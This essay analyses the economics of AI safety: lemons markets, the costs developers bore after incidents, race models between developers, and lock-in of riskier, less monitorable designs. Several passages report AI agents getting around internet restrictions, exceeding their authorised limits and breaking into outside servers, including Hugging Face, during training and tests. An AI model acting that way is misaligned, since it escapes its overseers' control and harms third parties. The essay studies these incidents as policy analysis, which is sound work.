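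In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens when only the seller knows the quality of what is being sold. In Anderson's retelling, a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and buyers cannot tell them apart. They first offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, buyers notice that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000. Anderson used this example to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. Anderson and Moore write that software developers get no reward for making their software more secure, because most users cannot tell the difference.

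Suppose a hospital would pay $30 a month per user for an AI system it knew was readable, and $20 for one it knew was less readable. The readable system costs $26 to provide and the other costs $18, so the readable one creates more value, $4 per user against $2. But a hospital that can't tell them apart, and thinks both equally likely, will pay at most $25. The readable system then loses at least $1 per user, and its developer has to drop it.

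The lemons argument assumes that sellers know the quality of what they are selling. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that sellers of security are just as ignorant as buyers. It cites a survey by the research company Forrester in which nearly all companies rated their own security controls equally effective, however many incidents they had had. The security market is probably a closer match for AI than the used-car market is. Developers know more than customers about how monitorable their models are, but nobody has a good estimate of how often a less monitorable model will cause a disaster. Making developers disclose what they know would therefore help with only part of the problem.

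Independent testing is the obvious remedy, but its effectiveness depends on who pays the testers. Anderson contrasts the American government's old Orange Book scheme, in which the government tested products it meant to rely on, with European and later international schemes in which the seller paid and could shop around for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. Anderson and Moore report that some schemes were so badly managed that approved products were less secure than ones picked at random.

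Even perfect information would not make buyers pay to protect strangers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer owners might spend $100 on software to protect themselves, but would hardly spend a dollar to stop someone using their machine to attack Amazon. The owner of an AI agent that might break into another company's servers is in the same position. Trout therefore expects markets to do a reasonable job of preventing errors that annoy customers, such as invented facts, but a poor job of preventing catastrophes that mostly hurt other people. Several AI companies have promised to defend their business customers against copyright claims, which fits this pattern because the customers would otherwise face those claims themselves.

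### What customers say they would pay for

The best evidence about customers concerns privacy, which should be the easiest kind of safety to sell because customers are themselves at risk. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on them. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

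Each participant also chose six times between two imaginary plans that differed in price and in how they handled data. From these choices Zou calculated what each protection was worth:

| Protection | Worth per month |
|---|---|
| No person reads the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 |

Participants named price as the main reason for 38% of their choices, more than any single protection. The amounts they would pay for protections were still substantial, rising to $15.24 for keeping people out of the conversation in highly sensitive tasks. But the choices were hypothetical, and Zou works for a company rather than a university. The top result is also a problem for safety, because a developer whose staff looked through conversations for signs of dangerous behaviour would be offering something these users would pay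 to avoid.

People may pay more readily when the protection is certain. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. Their average bid was close to the label's theoretical value, and users of a personalised AI service bid more than that. According to the paper, many real labels could not give such a guarantee. Nobody could honestly give one about a frontier model's behaviour either.

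Trust seems to have more effect on whether people pay for AI than on how much they pay. In the survey behind *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the odds that someone would pay a monthly fee for an AI agent were about 1.5 times as high with greater trust in AI. Among people willing to pay, those with more trust did not offer significantly more. The survey measured trust in AI generally, not in one developer, so it is only weak evidence that a reputation for safety could bring in customers but might not support a higher price. Extra customers at the same price would help a developer whose safer design costs the same to run, but would help less if the design made each customer more expensive to serve.

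In Zou's market figures, 59% of users who ranked both assistants trusted Anthropic's Claude more than OpenAI's ChatGPT, and 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Google's Gemini trusted Claude more. Yet Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users, against 58% for ChatGPT. It did well among people willing to spend money, with 34% of its users on a paid plan, and it was the main choice for a third of coding tasks. Zou did not ask whether the trust was related to safety. People who had used Claude ranked it much higher than people who had only heard of it, and a reputation that customers discover after signing up can keep them but does less to attract them.

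These surveys cover consumers, but businesses spend the most on AI. Kahn reports that many businesses are complaining about the cost of the most advanced models, and a cheaper design addresses that complaint. OpenAI had disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so a business that cared about this could have found out.

### What the 2026 incidents cost the developers

Developers do bear some of the costs of risk, as OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions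 on its internet access. It paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools.

OpenAI then dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic, whose own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

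Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry. At the end of September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

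These were private costs, and they raise *λ*. In the first example, the developer expects to pay $2 billion in damages if the accident happens. To change its mind, it would have to expect to lose another $4.7 billion through delays, legal fees and lost customers. That is about six weeks of revenue at the annual rate of more than $40 billion that The Business Times reported for OpenAI in August. A two-week training pause costs much less than two weeks of revenue, because the company keeps selling its existing models. Shelving a finished model could cost considerably more, depending on the length of the delay.

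Customers and investors do not seem to have left. The Axios report at the end of September, after the incidents and the first pauses, put OpenAI's annual revenue near $70 billion. The same week, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The revenue figure comes from unnamed sources. Astra also went on sale during this period, so sales might have grown even faster without the incidents. Still, any sales lost because of the incidents were too few to show in these figures.

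For a small and well-publicised accident, *λ* may exceed 1. The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data, and OpenAI may have lost more through its pauses than Hugging Face lost in the attack. But lost time and legal fees do not grow in proportion to the damage, and they cannot exceed what the company has to lose. Developers therefore have much stronger reasons to prevent embarrassing incidents than to prevent a catastrophe.

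These consequences also came from how the models behaved rather than from their architecture. The Senate inquiry concerns a break-in by agents, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it overstepped its authority, a fault customers would have noticed. OpenAI therefore has a reason to isolate its tests better and train more obedient models, but little reason to use fewer loops unless someone connects an accident to reasoning that nobody could read.

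When one developer's AI causes an accident, its competitors' reputations suffer too. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, public and regulatory backlash hurt the whole American nuclear industry, including companies that had run their plants well. Trout expects a comparable AI accident to hurt the whole AI industry in the same way. The developer that took the risk would have kept all of the savings up to the accident, but more careful rivals would share the loss of public trust.

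## How rivals push each other towards risk: the race models

Rival developers share the damage from one another's accidents and take one another's customers, so each one's best choice depends on what the others do. The adoption rule for a single developer leaves this out. Economists and AI researchers study this interaction with mathematical race models, in which rivals give up safety for a better chance of being first.

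### Two developers and two designs

In an invented example, two developers, A and B, each earn $1 billion a year with a safe design. If only one switches to a cheaper but riskier design, that developer takes $400 million of the other's yearly profit. The risky design also creates expected losses for both developers, because an accident would bring investigations and lost trust to the whole industry. A second risky design adds $100 million a year to each developer's expected losses. The table gives yearly profits in millions of dollars for two possible values of the loss each developer expects from the first risky design.

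| Who uses the risky design | If the first one costs each developer $200 million | If the first one costs each developer $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A 1,000, B 1,000 | A 1,000, B 1,000 |
| Only A | A 1,200, B 400 | A 900, B 100 |
| Only B | A 400, B 1,200 | A 100, B 900 |
| Both | A 700, B 700 | A 400, B 400 |

When the first risky design costs each developer $200 million, A earns more with the risky design whatever B does. A gets $1,200 million instead of $1,000 million if B stays safe, and $700 million instead of $400 million if B also chooses the risky design. B is in the same position, so both switch, and each ends up $300 million worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by testifying against the other.

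At $500 million, A prefers the safe design if B chooses the safe one (1,000 against 900) and the risky design if B chooses the risky one (400 against 100). This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. If both developers start with the same design, whether safe or risky, neither gains by switching alone.

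In general, let *g* be the profit that a lone adopter takes from its rival, *d*₁ the cost to each developer of the first risky design, and *d*₂ the further cost of the second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *g* is larger than both costs and a stag hunt if *d*₂ < *g* < *d*₁. If *g* is smaller than both, nobody switches. A stag hunt therefore requires the first risky design to do more damage than the second, as it would if one disaster could ruin the market for everybody.

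Trust does not solve a prisoner's dilemma. Even if A were certain that B would stay safe, A would gain $200 million by switching to the risky design, so only a change in the payoffs can stop it. A fine of more than $300 million on the risky design would make the safe one better for A whatever B did. A fine of $250 million would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because A would no longer switch alone but would still switch if B did.

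In a stag hunt, both developers can stay safe without a fine if each is confident enough that the other will. In the $500 million column, A does better with the safe design only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that B is also using it. If A is only 60% sure, it will switch to the riskier design, even though it would rather both stayed safe. Inspections or published designs could make developers confident enough without changing anybody's profits.

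People disagree about which game-theory model fits AI competition. They mostly debate how fast to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at or beyond human level. RAND, an American research institute, modelled the choice countries face in a race and concluded that incentives will probably continue to favour acceleration. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual prisoner's dilemma argument for racing, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, also rejects that argument.

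Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that either description can be right, depending on the size of the risk. In their model, each of two firms earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does, and every advance raises the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if its rival stops and to keep going if its rival keeps going.

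Fudenberg and Koh cite an exchange from January 2026 as a sign that AI companies are in the high-risk case. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather everyone held back than nobody did. To tell the high-risk case from a prisoner's dilemma, we would need to know whether either company would keep pausing if it could resume unnoticed, and neither man was asked that.

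### A race for first place

Real developers have more than two options, since they can run a model with more or fewer loops, or test it for longer or shorter. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose any level of safety. The race works like this:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
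3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI.
4. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The safety of the losing teams has no effect.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much skill matters. Dropping all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score, which can decide the race if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but helps little if they range from 0 to 10.

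Suppose there are two teams, neither knows how capable anybody is, and both choose the same *s*. Each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Its own win is worth *s* on average and its rival's is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The team gains *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now causes a disaster slightly more often. This costs it *ε*/2.

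The team keeps cutting safety until the gain from a further cut equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(2*e*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(2*e*). With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams choose *s* = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is also 1/2. If *μ* is at least 2*e*, a team never gains overall by cutting safety, so both choose complete safety. In the example, halving the enmity to *e* = 1/2 is enough for this.

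With *n* teams, the safety level becomes *μ*/(*en*). Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* still raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, but the team wins one time in *n*, so it gives less weight to the disasters it would cause as the winner. Five teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 each choose a safety level of 0.2, which leads to an 80% chance of disaster.

Information changes the result too. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams cut safety to stay in contention. If everyone knows everything, the second-best team can win only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by more than Δ, the gap in capability between them. It gives up once that would be worse for it than letting the leader win, so the leader can afford a safety level of Δ/*e* and no more. A narrow gap therefore makes the leader take large risks. The formulas in the paper give these chances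 of disaster for *μ* = 2:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. At *μ* = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

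The model suggests that looping at its present scale gives developers only a weak reason to race to the bottom. The savings measured so far are modest, which puts developers closer to the high-*μ* case, unless dozens of loops prove worthwhile in the largest models.

### Knowing what a rival is doing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about information. In its model, two firms can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster can strike only when the leading firm is ahead of safety research. The firms always race if that risk is low and slow to the pace of safety research if it is high. In between, either outcome can last. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because the firm can build a longer lead before its rival can respond.

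Delay matters in *Racing to Ruin* as well, where a firm that stops cannot start again. If a firm learns only slowly that its rival has stopped, stopping alone is unattractive and both may race until disaster comes. If news travels fast enough, both always stop eventually, but faster news also makes each firm more willing to wait for the other to stop first. If each firm thinks the other will probably never stop, both race to disaster. If each has moderate trust in the other's good sense, they may either stop at once or race on.

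The two results concern different kinds of information. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot react, so knowledge about rivals only shows them how close the contest is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so each can watch whether the other holds back and respond if it does not. A developer that publishes how many loops its model runs lets rivals see whether it is holding back, whereas benchmark scores mostly show them how close the contest is.

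Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers what would happen if every company published its research findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so nobody would gain by hurrying. In his model the companies then slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

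### Whether another competitor adds danger

Several recent models give different results for what happens when more companies join the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

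A year earlier, Mattias Polborn, one of the three, had also found in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) that a single developer would be safer than several. But in his model, two rivals are the worst case, and each additional rival makes every developer more careful.

Polborn's developers each choose how few restrictions to put on their technology, a number *x*. If the largest *x* that anyone chooses passes some unknown limit, a catastrophe hits everyone. Otherwise the developers compete for a prize, and each wins with probability

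*x*ᵢ^α / (*x*₁^α + … + *x*ₙ^α)

where *α* measures how decisive an advantage is. With *α* = 3, a developer whose technology is 10% stronger than its only rival's has odds of about 1.3 to 1, and with *α* = 30 it has odds of about 17 to 1. The catastrophe costs each developer 1 and the prize is worth *π* to it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe rises in a straight line with *x*, as in Polborn's own example, and the prize is worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost (*π* = 0.1). His formula then gives these chances of catastrophe:

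| Developers | Advantage matters moderately (*α* = 3) | Advantage is nearly decisive (*α* = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

Even with a prize that small, two developers in a nearly winner-takes-all contest accept a 42% chance of catastrophe. That chance then falls as more developers join, because taking slightly more risk is less likely to decide the winner among ten developers than between two. The harm a developer does to itself by taking that extra risk hardly changes, since a catastrophe is just as bad for it however many others are affected.

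Extra teams have the opposite effect in *Racing to the Precipice* because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A team that expects to lose therefore has little reason to worry about its own precautions. In Polborn's model, all developers use their technology, and any of them can cause the catastrophe. Polborn's assumption fits AI products on sale today better, because even a model with a small market share can break into somebody's servers.

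Polborn's other assumptions are weaker. He counts only the risk from the least careful developer, so a newcomer that copies the others' level of risk adds no danger. That might be right if all the danger came from passing one unknown limit. But the 2026 accidents happened separately at OpenAI and Anthropic, and each additional company is one more place where such accidents can start. His restrictions also cost nothing, so his developers never have to choose between spending on safety and spending on speed. His newcomers bring their own strength, whereas in the Chicago model they take a share of a fixed pool.

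He also assumes that the most reckless developer values the prize the same amount however many others join. This matters because that developer alone sets the level of risk in his model, and the others match it. If two developers valued the prize at 0.1 and a third joined that valued it at 0.3, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 6.7% to about 15%. Even a third developer that valued it at 0.112 would cancel the benefit of having one more competitor. The more companies there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them values the prize unusually highly.

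Polborn's result that two rivals are the worst case holds only if the prize is worth no more to the most reckless developer than it would lose in a catastrophe. He considers this a mild condition, and for human extinction it is. But a start-up that can lose only the $2 billion it owns, and hopes to win a market worth $20 billion, has a *π* of 10. With *α* = 3, his formula then gives a 56% chance of catastrophe with two developers and 62% with four, and the risk begins to fall only when more join. A company's inability to pay for the damage it does therefore distorts its own choice and also undermines the argument that more competitors are harmless.

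Gan shows how every company can become more careful while the total danger still grows. He models companies that decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A company accepts another month of delay only if that month removes enough danger, and he calls the required amount its hurdle:

hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*w*

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and *w* is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The first term grows with *N* because each company counts only one *N*th of the danger it adds. With the total danger held fixed at any given speed, Gan finds:

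| Companies | Hurdle per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the hurdle can fall when there are more than three companies, much as caution rises in Polborn's model. But there are then more companies that could cause the catastrophe, and total danger rose with the number of companies in every case Gan calculated, from one to five, even where each company was more careful.

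### Racing towards an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though AGI has negative value for them on average. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar range of conditions the "suicide region", which arises when everyone shares the risk and the winner takes nearly all of the prize.

Suppose a disaster would cost each of two companies $10 billion, and one of them will race whatever the other does, with a 10% chance of disaster. If the other company stays out, its expected loss is $1 billion. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 12%, so its expected loss from disaster is $1.2 billion. But it also gets a 50% chance of winning a $1 billion prize if there is no disaster, which is worth $440 million on average. Joining therefore leaves it with an expected loss of $760 million,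 $240 million less than if it stays out.

The Chicago researchers point out that this could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while building the technology as fast as they can. A rule that binds all the companies would relieve the pressure they put on each other. We would expect the same behaviour from a company that wants rules to keep newcomers out, so it does not confirm the model.

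### When one developer holds back

In the Chicago model, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more slowly leads its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals do not always slow down. When one company holds back, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But if a rival's odds were poor, a further month's lead may now be worth more to it, which is a reason to speed up. When one company slows down slightly, its rivals do the same only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each company keeps whether it wins or not.

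With two companies the threshold is zero, so a rival always follows. With three, the prize has to be more than three times as large for a rival to follow, with four more than eight times, and with five more than fifteen times. Setting an example is therefore most likely to work with few competitors. Even then, Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than the same restraint applied to all.

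Making developers pay for more of the harm does not end the race either. In Gan's standard case with three companies, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. It falls to 33% if each company gives full weight to the danger it adds but still competes for the prize, to 12% if the prize no longer depends on speed, and to 6% if the companies choose one speed together. If the prize for being early is as valuable as Gan assumes, raising *λ*, the developer's share of the harm, would leave much of the risk in place.

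### When better safety makes developers bolder

Drivers with better brakes may drive faster. This effect, known as risk compensation, can also cancel out the benefit of better safety technology in an AI race.

In Polborn's example, which is the extreme case, the chance of catastrophe depends on the number of developers, the size of the prize and how decisive an advantage is, but not on how much risk each step of extra freedom brings. Suppose each step is one more loop, which adds one percentage point of risk, and two developers settle on a 6.7% chance of catastrophe, or about seven loops. If better monitoring halves the risk per loop, they go up to about 13 loops and the chance of catastrophe stays the same.

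The safety benefit of better monitoring lasts only if developers reach a point where taking more risk no longer improves performance. If loops beyond the eighth added nothing, the developers would stop at eight and the danger would fall to 4%. Gao and colleagues found that gains shrink quickly after two loops. This is good news about monitoring as well as looping, because as long as it holds, a developer with better monitors has little reason to cancel the improvement by adding loops.

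Gan finds that faster racing cancels part of the benefit of better safety research. If companies learned 25% more from safety research each month and kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they speed up, and it falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements he tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. He gets a similar result when he makes every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, still far higher than it would be under a common speed limit. He therefore doubts that the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will slow the race, since it does not limit speed.

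In Gan's model, safety improves with time because companies keep learning every month. Waiting also allows more learning in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), so a developer that hurries gives up some of that knowledge. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. Firms there can advance without any risk as long as they don't get ahead of safety research, so the faster it moves, the less speed they give up by keeping pace with it. Firms may still race even when safety research is very fast.

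The disagreement depends on whether everyone recognises some level of development as safe. If they do, better safety technology moves that level and gives rivals something to agree on. If every step adds some risk, developers can treat better safety technology as permission to take more steps. Recurrent depth looks more like the second case, because nobody has identified a number of loops below which a model's reasoning is certain to stay readable.

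### How far the models fit the market

In most of these models, a prize goes to whoever is first or strongest, and much of the danger depends on how large and decisive that prize is. The present market does not seem to offer such a prize. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have similar revenues, and their customers can change supplier. Two other companies had released looped models within twelve weeks of the first report about Astra's. If Gan's estimate of *κ* were right, a twelve-week lead over two equal rivals would raise a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 38%.

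That estimate rests on Gan's assumption that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. He chose *κ* to produce that share rather than deriving it from market data. He took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he says that his numbers describe a scenario. The finding that the contest explains most of the race therefore follows partly from his assumptions. When he averages over the two orders in which he can remove the causes, the contest explains 65% of the gap between racing and coordination in the standard case, but 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

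Defenders of the race models can answer that the prize lies in the future. A company whose AI could do its own research might get so far ahead that nobody could catch up, and companies that expect this would race now even though they share today's market. This argument depends on what executives believe, which cannot be determined from a model.

Selling products also gives developers reasons to wait, which most race models leave out. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies release too early when the first seller has an advantage, and that this becomes more likely as their technologies grow more alike. But companies may also hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes. Both effects could apply to looping. If everybody uses nearly the same design, releasing first is one of the few ways to stand out, but a company that waits can see what went wrong for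 its rival.

Outsiders have little of the data that could narrow these disagreements. Customer numbers before and after each major release would show how much business a lead of a month or two wins, which is what *α* and *κ* stand for. Dated records of each model's testing time, loop count and monitorability would show whether developers cut corners after a rival's release.

Judging by its title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found experimental support for the prediction in *Racing to the Precipice* that teams take more risks when they know they are weak. An idealised game cannot show how large the effect is among companies with billions at stake. But the result suggests watching the developers in third or fourth place as closely as the leader, particularly if the least careful developer sets the pace for everybody, as in Polborn's model.

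## How a small advantage spreads and becomes hard to reverse

The race models describe developers who watch each other and plan ahead, but a risky design can also take over a market without such planning. Suppose several developers each pick a design once and never reconsider it, while customers, without thinking about risk, give a little more work each month to whichever AI models suit them. If the AI models with the riskier design gain work faster, that design's share of the market rises.

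### How fast a share grows

Let *x* be the riskier design's share of all the work that AI models do, and let *g* be its growth advantage. If the work done by riskier models grows by 12% a month and the work done by safer ones by 2%, *g* is about 0.1 a month. As long as *g* stays constant, the ratio between the two shares grows exponentially:

*x*ₜ/(1 − *x*ₜ) = [*x*₀/(1 − *x*₀)] · e^(*gt*)

A design that starts with 5% of the market has a ratio of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, against its rivals. It reaches half the market when e^(*gt*) equals 19, which takes 2.94/*g* months. That is about 29 months if its advantage, *g*, is 0.1 a month, and about six months if it is 0.5.

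| Months | Share if *g* = 0.02 | Share if *g* = 0.1 | Share if *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 12 | 6% | 15% | 96% |
| 24 | 8% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 48 | 12% | 86% | over 99.9% |

If a regulator takes two years to write a rule, the size of *g* determines whether the rule will apply to a minority design or to the whole industry.

As the riskier design gains market share, the average expected harm per task rises, even if nobody cuts a safety budget and neither design becomes more dangerous. If the riskier design causes three times as much expected harm per task as the safer one, the average is 1.1 times the safer design's level at a 5% share, 2 times at 50%, and 2.9 times at 95%.

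A constant *g* is a simplification, because the customers who gain most from a cheaper model probably switch first. The advantage may therefore shrink as the design spreads, and some customers may never switch. Nobody outside the companies can estimate *g* for looped models, because outsiders lack figures on how much work each design does. The modest savings measured so far suggest that *g* is nearer the low end of the table than the high end.

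### Natural selection without biology

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies this logic to AI in general. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection, none of which mentions genes:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ. Companies and armies will want AI agents suited to their own purposes, so there will be many kinds.
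- **Retention.** Each generation resembles the one before, which is what inheritance does in biology. Even a developer that trains a model from scratch reuses the architectures, data and training environments that worked last time.
- **Differing success.** Some variants spread faster than others, because customers buy them and competitors copy them.

He argues from this that the agents that spread will tend to have bad traits. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better, and companies that use it will gain on the others. He calls such agents selfish, meaning only that they behave in ways that help them spread at the expense of people. If some developers build well-behaved agents, he expects others to build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them.

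The three conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, and washing machines would also meet the conditions. Meeting them guarantees that some designs will spread faster than others, but doesn't determine which ones. The claim that dangerous designs outcompete safer ones therefore needs separate evidence about which designs sell.

In Hendrycks's account of the history of AI, people could inspect less at each step because performance counted for more. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess two decades later, was far stronger and more versatile, but nobody could work out its reasoning from its code. Chain of thought is a counterexample from after his paper, because developers adopted a more readable way of reasoning when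 it gave better answers. Selection therefore seems to favour performance whether or not it makes systems safer, which is a less gloomy conclusion than his but not a reassuring one.

One objection is that AI designs, unlike mutations, are deliberate choices. Developers decide which variants to build and discard those that fail their tests, and regulators can ban a design. This looks more like breeding than evolution in the wild, and breeders turned wolves into dogs that are safe to keep at home.

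But breeders also get traits they did not intend. Breeding bulldogs for flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe. People choose based on what they can see, and buyers of AI models can see price and ability much more easily than monitorability. Hendrycks similarly says that an AI that merely appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful.

He accepts that coordination could stop the process, but thinks it would have to be on an unprecedented scale. That may be too pessimistic. Lead in petrol was cheap, made engines run better and poisoned people who had no say, and governments eventually ended its use in cars everywhere. But the last country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars only in 2021, almost a century after it first went on sale.

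### When being ahead is itself an advantage

A design's growth advantage sometimes comes from the number of people who already use it, as well as from the design itself. Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that an early lead can then permanently decide which design wins.

The economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces Arthur's numbers. In the version that Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between designs A and B:

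- Half the buyers prefer A. With no other users, A is worth 10 to them and B is worth 8.
- The other half prefer B, and the values are the other way round.
- Every existing user adds 0.1 to a design's value for everyone who comes later, for example because engineers have found and fixed more of its faults.

A buyer who prefers B will still pick A if 8 + 0.1*n*ᴬ is greater than 10 + 0.1*n*ᴮ, where *n*ᴬ and *n*ᴮ are the numbers of existing users. This happens once A leads by more than 2/0.1 = 20 users. For example, with 81 users of A and 60 of B, A is worth 16.1 to this buyer and B is worth 16. In general, A's lead has to exceed the strength of the buyer's preference for B divided by the value of each extra user.

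Until one design is 21 buyers ahead, each new buyer moves the lead up or down by one, depending on which design they prefer. The lead changes as it would in a coin-tossing game, and takes about 440 buyers on average to reach 21. Every later buyer then chooses the leading design, whatever they would have preferred. An observer who knew all the buyers' preferences could predict that one design would take over, but not which.

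The odds change if one group's preference is weaker. Suppose buyers who prefer a readable design give it up when it is more than 10 users behind, while buyers who prefer the cheaper one stay with it until it is more than 30 behind. The cheaper design then wins about three times in four, even though equal numbers of buyers prefer each.

In the remaining quarter of cases, the readable design wins, and its lead protects it too. Lock-in, when a technology stays dominant because so many people already use it, can therefore preserve a safe design as well as a risky one.

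Waiting makes the result more expensive to change. When A is 15 ahead, buyers who prefer B still choose it without a subsidy. When A is 50 ahead, a buyer who prefers B would need a subsidy of more than 3 to choose it, and one who prefers A would need more than 7. Both figures rise by 0.1 with each further sale of A.

In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) warned that if a government wants to keep two such technologies in use, a small subsidy to the loser will have no effect, while a large one may drive out the winner. He also described an exception, in which the benefit of extra users runs out at some point and the two technologies can share the market.

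### How light water took over nuclear power

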